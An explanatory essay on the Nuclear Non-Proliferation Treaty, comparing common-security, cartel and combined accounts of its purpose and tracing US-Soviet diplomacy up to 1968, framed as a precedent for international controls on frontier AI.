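# Nuclear non-proliferation as a model for AI controls: common security or great-power interest?

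## What does the Non-Proliferation Treaty require, and what is disputed about its purpose?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, and almost every state has since joined. The treaty recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew and tested its first device in 2006. The world therefore has nine nuclear-armed states, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

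Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference, in May 2026, ended without an agreed document, like the two before it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the failure to a deadlock over Iran. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds wider divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful use. Some member governments regard the treaty as a common defence against nuclear war, while others see it as a way for nuclear-armed states to stop everyone else from getting the bomb.

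### What the text requires

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in the official text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has a preamble and eleven articles. Under Article I, each nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and not to help, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. The ban on transfer covers every recipient, while the ban on help covers only non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States therefore may not give Britain a finished weapon, but Article I does not stop it from helping Britain build its own.

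Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, manufacture them, or seek or accept help in manufacturing them. Neither Article I nor Article II defines when research becomes "manufacture". The two articles also do not mention weapons that a nuclear-weapon state stations on an ally's soil while keeping control of them. That omission matters for nuclear sharing, the practice of giving allies a part in holding or delivering another state's weapons.

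Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and accept safeguards, the agency's inspections and material accounting, on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Inspectors track the material because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either is a large industrial undertaking. The state declares what it holds and where. Inspectors then measure, take samples, fix seals and compare their findings with the state's records. An unexplained shortfall may mean that material has gone to a weapons programme. The agency predates the treaty. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Watson Institute, 2019) recounts that the two superpowers began sharing nuclear technology with their allies in the 1950s and soon afterwards created the IAEA together to put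 safeguards on such assistance.

Article III also bars every party from providing nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply to the material. Only non-nuclear-weapon states, however, must accept inspections. Some of them have also agreed to an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers. Perkovich and Choubey (2010), in *Nonproliferation's Contribution*, report that Brazil, South Africa and Egypt blocked efforts to make the protocol universal, partly because they thought the nuclear powers were doing too little to make the nuclear order fairer.

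Safeguards can reveal a possible violation, but they cannot stop a state that refuses inspections. Before the war of 2026, the IAEA checked Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium every week, according to Antena 3's *Iranul plănuiește retragerea din tratatul care interzice producerea de noi arme nucleare* (2026). The fighting made those checks impossible, and in June the agency's Board of Governors demanded that Iran account for the material and let inspectors in. The treaty contains no penalty for a breach, but the Board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states holds a veto. The Board referred Iran in September by 23 votes to three, with Russia and China among those opposed, according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, a report from the partisan Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed News.

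Under Article IV, non-nuclear-weapon states receive in return an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and a share in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. This right is in tension with the rest of the treaty, because the plants that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. A government can enrich uranium or separate plutonium in full compliance with its obligations and decide later whether to use the material for weapons.

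Under Article VI, every party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. As worded, the article requires only negotiation. It sets no deadline for reducing arsenals, and it provides no inspectors to verify reductions and no body to rule on good faith. Whether the nuclear powers have complied remains in dispute.

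Article IX separates the two classes by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualifies because it first tested in 1964, but India first tested in 1974 and could join only by giving up its weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment. Under Article VIII, a majority of all parties must approve it, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA Board at the time. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can therefore block any change to its own status.

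Article X lets a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state judges the events for itself, but must give three months' notice, with reasons, to the other parties and the Security Council. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the country's Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal. Iran was still a party at that date. Article X also called for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. On 11 May 1995 the parties chose to extend it indefinitely, and non-nuclear-weapon states gave up the leverage that a fixed term would have left them.

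The treaty's articles do not commit the nuclear-weapon states to defend a country that gives up nuclear weapons, or even to refrain from attacking it. Perkovich (2017), in *The Brittle Nuclear Order*, counts such pledges among the "implicit or explicit bargains" of 1968, but they are not part of the treaty. The American Society of International Law's reprint, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), lists a separate Security Council resolution on security assurances.

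### Three accounts of its purpose

Diplomats describe the treaty as resting on three pillars: non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use. In *Nuclear Collisions*, Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues show that views of the treaty's purpose depend on how these pillars are ranked. Western non-proliferation circles see stopping the spread of nuclear weapons as the purpose, and the other pillars as secondary or even as design flaws. Many non-nuclear-weapon states treat all three as equal parts of one bargain, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries, puts disarmament first. Both camps can call the treaty a common good while disagreeing about what the nuclear powers owe in return.

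On the *common-security account*, the NPT exists because nearly every state is safer when fewer states have the bomb. In the words of its preamble, proliferation "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war". Perkovich argues that nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive, that deterrence, where it helps to avoid conflict, is easier to manage with fewer nuclear-armed actors, and that a fast spread could outrun governments' ability to adapt. A state that forgoes the bomb also needs to know that its neighbour has done the same, and it learns this through inspections. Perkovich and Choubey expect the effect to build on itself, since each new member makes it safer for the others to forgo the bomb.

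This account can allow for inequality. In *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) Joseph Nye, a Harvard scholar who had worked on non-proliferation in the Carter administration, argued that unequal possession could be morally acceptable on four conditions, which *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013) summarises. The weapons must serve only self-defence, their owners must take special care to reduce the risk of use, other states must keep their independence, and the owners must take steps to rely on the weapons less. Nye accepted inequality because he thought that both total disarmament and a more equal distribution of the bomb would make nuclear war more likely. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, disputed the premise that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous. He held that more nuclear states "may be better", because the bomb makes its owners cautious.

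On the *cartel account*, the states with nuclear weapons made the treaty to keep their advantage over the rest. Just as a commercial cartel limits competition to protect its members' profits, these states limit the spread of nuclear weapons to protect their freedom of action. *The Nonproliferation Complex* explains that this freedom is worth protecting because a state with a nuclear arsenal is much harder to coerce, let alone overthrow. Miller and colleagues quote a Brazilian expert who calls the regime a "politically driven tool in the hands of the United States". Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference, considers the treaty "heavily weighted" towards the nuclear-weapon states, though he wants it to work. According to Khatiri's *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026), an Iranian hardline faction cited the division into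 haves and have-nots as a reason to leave in October 2026.

Critics who see the treaty as a cartel disagree about whose interests it serves. Some say it let Washington and Moscow preserve their special rank, even at their allies' expense. Others say the United States uses it to put pressure on governments it dislikes while making exceptions for friends. The idea of a cartel of all five recognized nuclear-weapon states fits the record less well. France gained privileged status from the treaty's cut-off date, yet it abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968, according to the roll call printed by the IAEA.

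Coe and Vaynman (2015) give the *combined account* in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. They use a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically how each state's best choice depends on what others do. In their model, most states comply willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. A few want the bomb regardless, and if they succeed, restraint becomes less worthwhile for everyone else. The superpowers must therefore coerce these few through collusion, which means cooperating despite their rivalry to deny the weapon to third states. Acting together divides the burden and keeps either superpower from exploiting the other's restraint. They can manage this coercion only because most states comply without it.

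These accounts differ mainly over what keeps a state from arming. If two neighbours would each rather stay without the bomb as long as the other does, reliable inspection is enough, and the common-security account can explain the treaty without any coercion. If each would gain by arming whatever the other did, but both would be worse off if both armed than if neither did, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Inspection alone does not solve this, because each side will cheat even when it knows that the other is honest. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* models proliferation as many such dilemmas between local rivals, which the superpowers resolve with a mix of threats and bribes. The combined account depends on few states having faced such a dilemma, which is an empirical question.

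### Motive, design and effect

Much of the argument over the NPT mixes three questions that need different evidence: what its makers wanted, whom its rules favour, and what its rules caused. Evidence of motive has to come from the record of the negotiations, and from what governments gave up as well as what they said they wanted. Whom the rules favour is fairly clear from the text, because inspection, the renunciation of nuclear weapons and the fixed cutoff date for nuclear-weapon status all burden the states without such weapons. Judging the treaty's effects requires a comparison with a world without it, which nobody can observe.

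The motives behind the non-proliferation regime and its effects are separate questions. *The Nonproliferation Complex*, among the sharpest attacks on the regime, grants that many of the founders were genuinely committed to nuclear peace, but argues that institutions later adapted the project to suit the great powers. In a passage that Maddux and Macdonald (2017) reproduce in *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Francis Gavin argues that national interest drives American efforts against proliferation, and that global security may be a welcome by-product. If both are right, people sincerely committed to peace helped to build an unequal order, and governments that enforced it out of self-interest may have made the world safer.

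Avoiding nuclear war is itself a great-power interest, so peace and interest are not strict alternatives. The United States and the Soviet Union stood to lose their cities in such a war, and an ally with its own bomb might start one and pull its patron in. Denying that ally the bomb reduced the danger and kept the superpower's influence over the ally, so proof that the superpower acted from interest does not disprove the common-security account. But a warning from the British historian E. H. Carr applies to that account: dominant states readily present their own interest in peace as the interest of the whole world. A state content with its position has less to lose from keeping the international order fixed than one that hopes to rise.

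The informative cases are those in which a safer policy would put a superpower at a disadvantage. A superpower that cuts its own arsenal reduces a danger to others but loses some of its rank. One that denies the bomb to an ally may weaken that ally against the main enemy. The table shows what to expect in such cases under each account.

| Question | Common-security account | Cartel account | Combined account |
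|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text? | Many states, with real concessions to those without the bomb | The states with the bomb, with little room for others to change it | The two superpowers, on terms that most others would accept |
| Whom did the powers press hardest? | States whose bomb would most raise the risk of war, friend or rival | States whose bomb would cost the powers most influence | The few holdouts, allies included, with both superpowers pressing |
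| Did the powers limit themselves? | Yes, because their own arsenals are part of the danger | Only where a limit also preserved their lead | Only as far as the willing majority required |
| Why did others join? | They felt safer if their neighbours also abstained | Pressure, dependence, or promises that the powers did not mean to keep | Most for safety, a few under threat |
| What happens when enforcement harms an ally? | The powers apply the rule anyway | They bend it when the ally is worth more to them than the lost advantage | Each restrains its own allies while the other does the same |

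Some evidence fits more than one account of the treaty's purpose. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, note that the United States used persuasion and coercion on allies as well as adversaries. That counts against the version of the cartel account in which allies are spared pressure, but it is consistent with a cartel of the two superpowers and with the other accounts. Almost any mixture of consent and pressure can seem to confirm the combined account, but the evidence supports it only if coercion was rare and the superpowers acted together. If they did act together, the regime is also more vulnerable than its membership suggests. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that growing competition among the great powers is eroding the cooperation the regime depends on.

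### Why the question has returned with AI

A few companies, in even fewer countries, build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These companies depend on compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run the models, and access to it is very uneven. If the models can help people make weapons or break into computer networks, or if their makers could lose control of them, most governments have a reason to want limits on who builds them. But the leading states are best placed to write those limits, and the limits could keep them in the lead. A government that hears the proposal from a leading state will suspect, as India said of the NPT throughout the Cold War, that the rules would make its subordination permanent. Nearly sixty years of nuclear diplomacy offer some evidence on when that suspicion is justified, and on whether states that hold it may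 still be better off accepting the rules.

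## Why did the United States and the Soviet Union decide to stop the spread?

Between 1945 and the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each shared or withheld nuclear technology depending on which helped it in the Cold War. The Soviet Union helped China work towards a bomb and then stopped. The United States stopped sharing nuclear technology with Britain, later resumed, and for several years promoted a nuclear fleet in which West Germany would have taken part. Yet in August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty.

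Historians have attributed the change to an American wish for freedom of action, the disobedience of allies that had built the bomb, the growing Soviet ability to strike the United States combined with the problem of Germany, and a mixture of internationalist ideals and hierarchy. Declassified documents contain some evidence for each explanation. They suggest that fear of a German bomb was the main Soviet motive and that American motives shifted over time.

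### From monopoly to nuclear sharing

American policy began with secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the government from exchanging information on the industrial use of atomic energy with any other country until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. The ban applied even to Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs and whose wartime leader, Winston Churchill, had Franklin Roosevelt's written promise that the collaboration would continue after the war. Few members of Congress knew of the promise, and most of the Act's supporters wanted to guard a secret, so the Act is weak evidence of a plan to deny allies the bomb. It also failed to stop Britain, which decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952.

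In June 1946, while Congress was still debating the Act, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control to the United Nations. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to the plants that produce bomb material. It would inspect all countries, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only in the last stages, once the controls were working.

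A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons within three months, then settle the controls. Whatever Baruch intended, Moscow had reasons to refuse his terms. Foreign inspectors would enter a closed country, and an authority in which the United States and its friends held the majority would run Soviet nuclear industry. The Soviet Union would lose the protection of its veto, while the Americans would keep the bomb and the knowledge of how to make it throughout the transition. Stalin had also already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. It is hard to judge American motives from the offer. A government determined to keep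 its advantage for good would not have offered to give up its monopoly, but Washington offered to do so only after every other state had submitted to control.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and in the following decade both superpowers began to share nuclear technology. President Dwight Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a programme of civilian nuclear assistance, in 1953. His disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, told colleagues in 1956 that American policy should "prevent, retard, or minimize" weapons programmes abroad, according to Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian who contributed to Maddux and Macdonald's review forum. At the same time, the United States was giving allied forces access to nuclear weapons. Sokolski, in *What Does the History of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Tell Us*, describes the "dual key" system that began in 1953 with nuclear artillery. American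 soldiers kept the warheads, allied armies had guns that could fire them, and both governments had to agree before the warheads could be fired.

In practice, American control became looser. Congressional investigators found German aircraft fuelled, ready to take off and loaded with American nuclear weapons. In 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to allow the transfer of weapons materials, parts and designs to countries that had already made "substantial progress" on a bomb. The amendment let Washington resume its help to Britain, but American officials later recognised that it also rewarded countries for getting a weapons programme under way.

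Leopoldo Nuti, an Italian historian of the Cold War, explains nuclear sharing as a response to the crises of 1956 and 1957, which had badly shaken NATO. The Eisenhower administration hoped that giving allies some access to American weapons would keep them from building a fully independent European force. Nuti thinks the policy instead increased European interest in the bomb.

Soviet policy was no more consistent. Moscow agreed in 1957 to help China build nuclear weapons, then withdrew the offer in 1959 as relations worsened. Yet in 1956 and 1957 it proposed a ban on nuclear weapons in Central Europe because it objected to the American weapons in Germany. The Soviet Union therefore opposed German access to nuclear weapons before it opposed proliferation in general.

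### The Irish Resolution

Ireland, a neutral state, was the first to propose an agreement dealing only with the spread of nuclear weapons. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, brought the idea to the UN General Assembly in the autumn of 1958. Hunt recounts in *The Nuclear Club* that Aiken wanted to "preserve a Pax Atomica while we build a Pax Mundi". He thought the balance between the superpowers was dangerous but manageable, and he did not make his proposal depend on their disarmament.

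Aiken was more worried about accidental war and about "catalytic" war, in which a third country's weapons draw the superpowers into a conflict neither planned. He compared a new nuclear force suddenly appearing to a gun pushed through a neighbour's window. A neighbour that could not survive a first strike and retaliate might attack at once. He also warned that because power reactors produce plutonium, more governments would face pressure at home to build nuclear weapons. Under his proposal, nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons, and other states would neither make nor acquire them and would accept inspection. Sokolski argues that nuclear states did not also need to offer disarmament or technology, because the bargain made both sides safer.

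The United States and the Soviet Union judged the Irish proposals by how they would affect NATO. No NATO country was ready to support Aiken in 1958, and he withdrew his draft after two weeks. In 1959 the United States voted for a new version, but the Soviet Union objected that it would still let Washington place weapons in Europe as long as it kept control of them. In 1960 Ireland asked the nuclear powers to declare at once that they would not give up control of their weapons or pass on the information needed to make them. The Soviet Union supported this version, but the United States opposed it because Washington was then offering NATO a missile force of its own.

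In 1961 Sweden proposed asking non-nuclear countries on what conditions they might refuse to receive nuclear weapons on their territory. The United States objected because its allies were hosting such weapons. The General Assembly nevertheless adopted an Irish resolution unanimously that December. The resolution concerned "control" of nuclear weapons, which each superpower could interpret in its own way. The Americans thought the word allowed the dual-key system, while the Soviets hoped it would keep the Germans away from the bomb.

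### The Multilateral Force and West Germany

The missile force was the main obstacle to a treaty for the next four years. The Eisenhower administration proposed the Multilateral Force (MLF) in 1960, and under John F. Kennedy it became a plan for surface ships that would carry American Polaris missiles and crews from several NATO countries. The allies would own the fleet jointly, and the United States would keep a veto over firing the missiles. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to manufacture nuclear weapons on its soil. American supporters of the MLF thought that a share in the fleet would give West Germany enough status and protection to keep it from wanting nuclear weapons of its own.

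Soviet leaders expected the Multilateral Force (MLF) to bring West Germany closer to having its own nuclear weapons. They thought German officers would learn to handle strategic missiles and that the American veto might not last. They had some reason to doubt the veto would last, because Washington wanted to keep open the possibility of a nuclear force for a politically united Western Europe. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union within living memory, and the West German government still refused to accept the country's division.

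For a time, American officials thought they could have both the multilateral nuclear fleet (MLF) and a treaty. In June 1964, Secretary of State Dean Rusk suggested sending Moscow a draft treaty with a letter stating that the MLF should not lead to new national nuclear forces, according to the State Department's *Summary of Actions*. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which handled the negotiations, had wanted the fleet's members to formally renounce nuclear weapons, but Rusk disliked asking them for a declaration that other countries did not have to make. Moscow was not satisfied with such assurances.

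Yet Washington already regarded Moscow as its essential partner. The State Department's *Draft Position Paper*, from later in 1964, called for negotiations "initially with the Soviet Union". It supported including China in the treaty, partly because of India's fears, but advised against making Chinese participation a condition.

### The French and Chinese tests

France tested its first bomb in February 1960 and China in October 1964. *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (National Security Archive, 2008) reports that American intelligence had warned of as many as 15 countries with incentives to follow. A month after the Chinese test, Walt Rostow, then the State Department's head of policy planning, wrote a secret memorandum for a committee reviewing American policy. The memorandum, *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (Rostow, 1964), examined why governments wanted the bomb.

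Rostow thought Britain had sought the bomb chiefly out of national pride, to keep a place in top-level diplomacy and to gain influence over Washington. France wanted much the same, along with equality with Britain, a last resort if the defence of Germany failed, and a counterweight to Germany. China, he thought, had similar motives and also hoped to put pressure on its neighbours. States that build national forces and claim the right to fire them, he wrote, "thereby circumscribe the U.S. commitment to their defense". He suggested using this as a warning, but admitted that the threat was so powerful that it was hard to word properly.

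American officials had meanwhile considered stopping China by force. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Planners in Washington examined air strikes, sabotage and raids by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan. A State Department study in the spring of 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance enough to justify the risks. That September Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack for the time being, but agreed to ask again whether Moscow would join in some form of action. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, treated a Chinese bomb as something both governments would have to accept.

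The United States was willing to discuss an attack on China with the Soviet Union, its main rival, which shows how seriously it took the danger of a Chinese bomb. The episode is weaker evidence of a shared policy, because the Soviet Union declined. If the Soviet government had seen China's bomb as the main problem, it could have said so then, although openly cooperating with the United States against another communist state would have lost it much support among its followers.

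### The Gilpatric report

After the Chinese test, Johnson asked ten outside advisers to review American policy. Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, chaired the group, which included the former CIA director Allen Dulles. In its secret report of January 1965, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation unanimously concluded that the United States should greatly intensify its efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. The members had disagreed at first, and they found a "significant diversity of views" in the government about whether prevention was feasible and what it would cost.

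The committee argued that new nuclear forces, even friendly ones, would complicate deterrence between the superpowers and increase suspicion among neighbours, and that some would eventually threaten the United States directly. With each new nuclear state, it wrote, "our diplomatic and military influence would wane", and Americans would be tempted to retreat into isolation. The committee did not believe Washington could allow a few helpful exceptions. An Indian or Japanese bomb might balance China's, but Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably respond, and then Germany could hardly be expected to abstain.

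The passage on influence supports the view that American leaders wanted to protect their own position, but other parts of the report are hard to explain as a simple defence of privilege. The committee thought that other countries would not go without nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race. It recommended a full test ban, an end to the production of bomb material, and a freeze on missiles and bombers with cuts of perhaps 30 per cent. It also proposed economic penalties strong enough to reverse a decision to build the bomb, and "strong pressure" on friends as well as neutrals, including Germany, France, Japan, Israel, India and Sweden, to join a treaty.

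The members disagreed about how to keep West Germany from building its own bomb. Some thought that the MLF, or Britain's proposed alternative, an Atlantic Nuclear Force, might be essential. Others preferred closer consultation on nuclear planning, backed by a warning that American troops would not stay in a nuclear-armed Germany. A third group wanted to appeal to German hopes of reunification. They all agreed, however, that the effort to secure a treaty should not wait until this question was settled.

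Johnson did not adopt the programme. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that Rusk had "real doubts" about it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The administration drafted a directive to carry out the recommendations but never issued it, according to source notes in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Six months later the agencies were still quarrelling. ACDA wanted to tell the mission at NATO that policy was under review, but the sentence saying so was missing from the telegram that reached Rusk, and the agency complained that nobody had told it. The report is therefore much better evidence of what influential advisers thought than of why the government acted.

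In his public *Statement by the President to the Members of the Committee*, Johnson (1965) placed the subject within "the pursuit of peace" and did not mention American influence. The secret report also discussed the danger of nuclear war at length, so its contrast with the public statement does not prove that peace was a pretext.

The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Secretary of State Rusk* (1965) summarises a talk on 9 July 1965 in which Rusk discussed the report with the West German ambassador, Heinrich Knappstein. Rusk did not intend to publish the report or show it to other governments. A few days earlier, the West German foreign minister had said publicly that a multilateral force (MLF) or something similar would allow his country to renounce nuclear weapons of its own, so Bonn was still using its abstention as a bargaining chip.

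### The drafts of 1967

By then the MLF was losing support. Britain and France opposed it, most of the other allies were lukewarm, and Johnson had stopped pressing them in December 1964. In the second half of 1966, American and Soviet negotiators agreed on the wording of Article I's ban on transferring nuclear weapons, on which the rest of the treaty depended. The ban covered transfers to groups of states as well as single countries, so the United States had to give up the idea of a jointly owned fleet. It did not affect the American weapons already in Europe. The Soviet Union stopped contesting that arrangement and accepted that NATO members would consult one another about the weapons' use.

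On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts to the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, the UN-backed body negotiating the treaty in Geneva. Both drafts left the article on inspections blank because the two countries had not yet agreed on it. They presented a joint draft in March 1968.

The two governments still described the treaty's purpose differently. Hunt reports that in April 1968 the American ambassador to the UN told the General Assembly's First Committee that the treaty served all three of the aims now called its pillars. Later that day the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, said it had one predominant motive, which was to close "all channels, both direct and indirect" to weapons of mass destruction. The word "indirect" recalls the long Soviet campaign against the MLF.

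### Freedom of action or disobedient allies?

Francis Gavin, the American historian who sees proliferation as a matter of national interest, traces American "strategies of inhibition" back to 1945. Washington used treaties, threats and security guarantees to keep both friends and enemies from acquiring independent nuclear forces, and tried to limit the damage when these efforts failed. In his view, this was as central to American strategy as containing communism and opening markets. The strategies reflect the concern for freedom of action that the cartel account describes. In his introduction to *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), he extends the point about national interest to Moscow, writing that the superpowers colluded "not out of any noble goal".

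The Gilpatric committee's sentence about waning influence supports Gavin's account. So does a speech, quoted by Hunt, that Rostow gave to American officers in May 1968, when he was Johnson's national security adviser. The State Department had presented the treaty to the public as an exercise in détente, the easing of tension with Moscow. Few documents state the cartel account as plainly as Rostow did when he told the officers that both superpowers had a compelling interest in stopping "the potential diffusion of power at its most important point".

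Gavin's argument is weaker on continuity. Roehrlich points out that the Johnson administration, in its background papers, credited every U.S. government since 1945 with a policy against proliferation and left out Atoms for Peace. Claiming a consistent policy was useful to officials who were trying to win support for a treaty. Gavin accepts that there was a "dramatic shift" in the mid-1960s because of China and West Germany. Macdonald questions the method, because if nuclear sharing and the MLF also count as efforts to prevent proliferation, it is hard to name an American policy that would not.

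Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman put more weight on the superpowers' change of attitude. Until well into the 1960s, they argue, each superpower saw advantages in letting selected client states have nuclear weapons. France then defied the United States within NATO, and China broke with the Soviet Union. After dealing with these "newly obstreperous" allies, both superpowers became willing to accept the burden of enforcing a general ban.

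Rostow's memorandum and the Gilpatric committee's positions both support part of this. Rostow listed greater influence within one's own bloc among the attractions of the bomb, and thought that Britain and France had both sought that influence. The committee wanted Washington to declare France's independent force unacceptable and to merge even the force of Britain, a loyal ally, into a joint one.

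The order of events fits less well. Moscow ended its nuclear aid to China five years before the Chinese test, so the two countries had fallen out before China had the bomb. Charles de Gaulle was likewise demanding more independence from Washington before France had tested one. In both cases the bomb may have been a result of disobedience more than its cause. The superpowers could still have concluded that a rebellious ally is worse with the bomb than without it. To confirm that they did, historians would need Soviet documents that connect the break with China to the decision to seek a treaty.

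### Parity, Germany and internationalism

Nuti doubts that unruly allies had such influence. He argues that while the Soviet Union could not effectively strike the United States, Washington could strengthen NATO by sharing nuclear weapons without much risk to itself. Once Soviet missiles could destroy American cities, a nuclear war started by an ally's decision or a lapse of control in Europe would kill Americans at home. The crises over Berlin and Cuba made both governments aware of this danger, and they needed to stabilise Europe. For Moscow that meant keeping the bomb from West Germany, and Nuti insists that Germany, rather than China, was the main Soviet concern throughout.

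His best evidence is a remark by a Soviet diplomat at the UN, which he takes from the historian Balazs Szalontai. "The treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany), the diplomat said. He thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one would risk a third world war. One diplomat's remark cannot establish a government's policy, but it matches what Moscow did, from its proposals for Central Europe in the 1950s to its long resistance to the MLF. It also counts against the idea that China's behaviour had changed Soviet minds.

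Nuti's explanation of American policy is weaker. If parity means equal arsenals, it came too late to explain the policy, since the United States still had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union in 1962. His argument is stronger if it rests on vulnerability, which a few dozen missiles were enough to create. But Washington went on promoting the MLF for two years after the Cuban crisis. Nuti can reply that the fleet would have kept the final decision in American hands, and that Washington never followed the French general Pierre Gallois's advice to encourage allied bombs as a way of keeping Moscow under pressure. That explains why the Americans refused to give up control, but not why they sacrificed a fleet that would have preserved it.

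Hunt's doctoral dissertation, *Into the bargain*, argues that Johnson traded the MLF, a proposed NATO nuclear fleet, for the treaty partly to quiet opposition at home to the Vietnam War. In the spring of 1966 the administration's chief disarmament negotiator did tell Rusk that, because of Vietnam, the United States badly needed to show that it was serious about arms control. Sokolski gives a simpler reason, that Germany and other NATO members had lost interest in the fleet. The dates are consistent with both explanations. Johnson stopped pressing the allies before the large escalation of 1965, so the war cannot explain his first retreat, but it may explain why he accepted a text in 1966 that ruled the fleet out.

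Hunt and Nuti also disagree about détente. Nuti considers the treaty partly a result of the superpowers' decision to accept the status quo in Europe. Hunt's dissertation treats détente more as a result of nuclear diplomacy than as a cause of it. The partial test ban of 1963 came before serious progress on the treaty, which supports Nuti's view, although the test ban was also a product of nuclear diplomacy. Johnson announced talks on limiting strategic arms on the day the treaty opened for signature, which supports Hunt's view.

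In *The Nuclear Club*, Hunt gives ideals a larger role than the other three explanations do. Diplomats from many countries wanted law to govern nuclear technology, and Ireland had proposed the central bargain when neither superpower would support it. But Washington and Moscow then built that bargain into an order that confirmed their own status. Hunt calls the outcome "a marriage of convenience between humanitarian ideals and U.S. military supremacy". In his account, the Soviet Union wanted to restrain West Germany, isolate China, and help socialist parties in Europe and Latin America.

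Hunt's account is broad enough to fit Rostow's speech, the Soviet diplomat's remark and Aiken's appeals, but that breadth also makes it hard to disprove. The part most open to challenge would be the influence of the internationalists. The Irish articles survived because, after 1966, they suited both superpowers. Whether ideals did more than make a superpower agreement look respectable depends on how much other governments could change the 1967 drafts against the wishes of Washington and Moscow.

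## Why did most other states sign, and why did some refuse?

The drafts of August 1967 protected peaceful uses only in a short article and had no disarmament article or end date. Other governments then won a disarmament article, wider rights to civil technology, an initial term of 25 years and provision for repeated reviews, though they had asked for considerably more. The UN General Assembly endorsed the revised treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions.

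### What the other governments asked for

West Germany protested before the drafts were public. The United States had told its allies about its talks with the Soviet Union but had not consulted them on the wording, and Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger publicly attacked William Foster, the chief American negotiator. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's declassified history (2025), West Germany eventually settled for a set of written American interpretations, which Foster gave to his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, in April 1967. Under these interpretations, the treaty covers only what it forbids and does not affect NATO's existing nuclear arrangements or the right of a future European federation to inherit a member's arsenal. Roshchin observed only that unilateral interpretations did not bind the Soviet Union.

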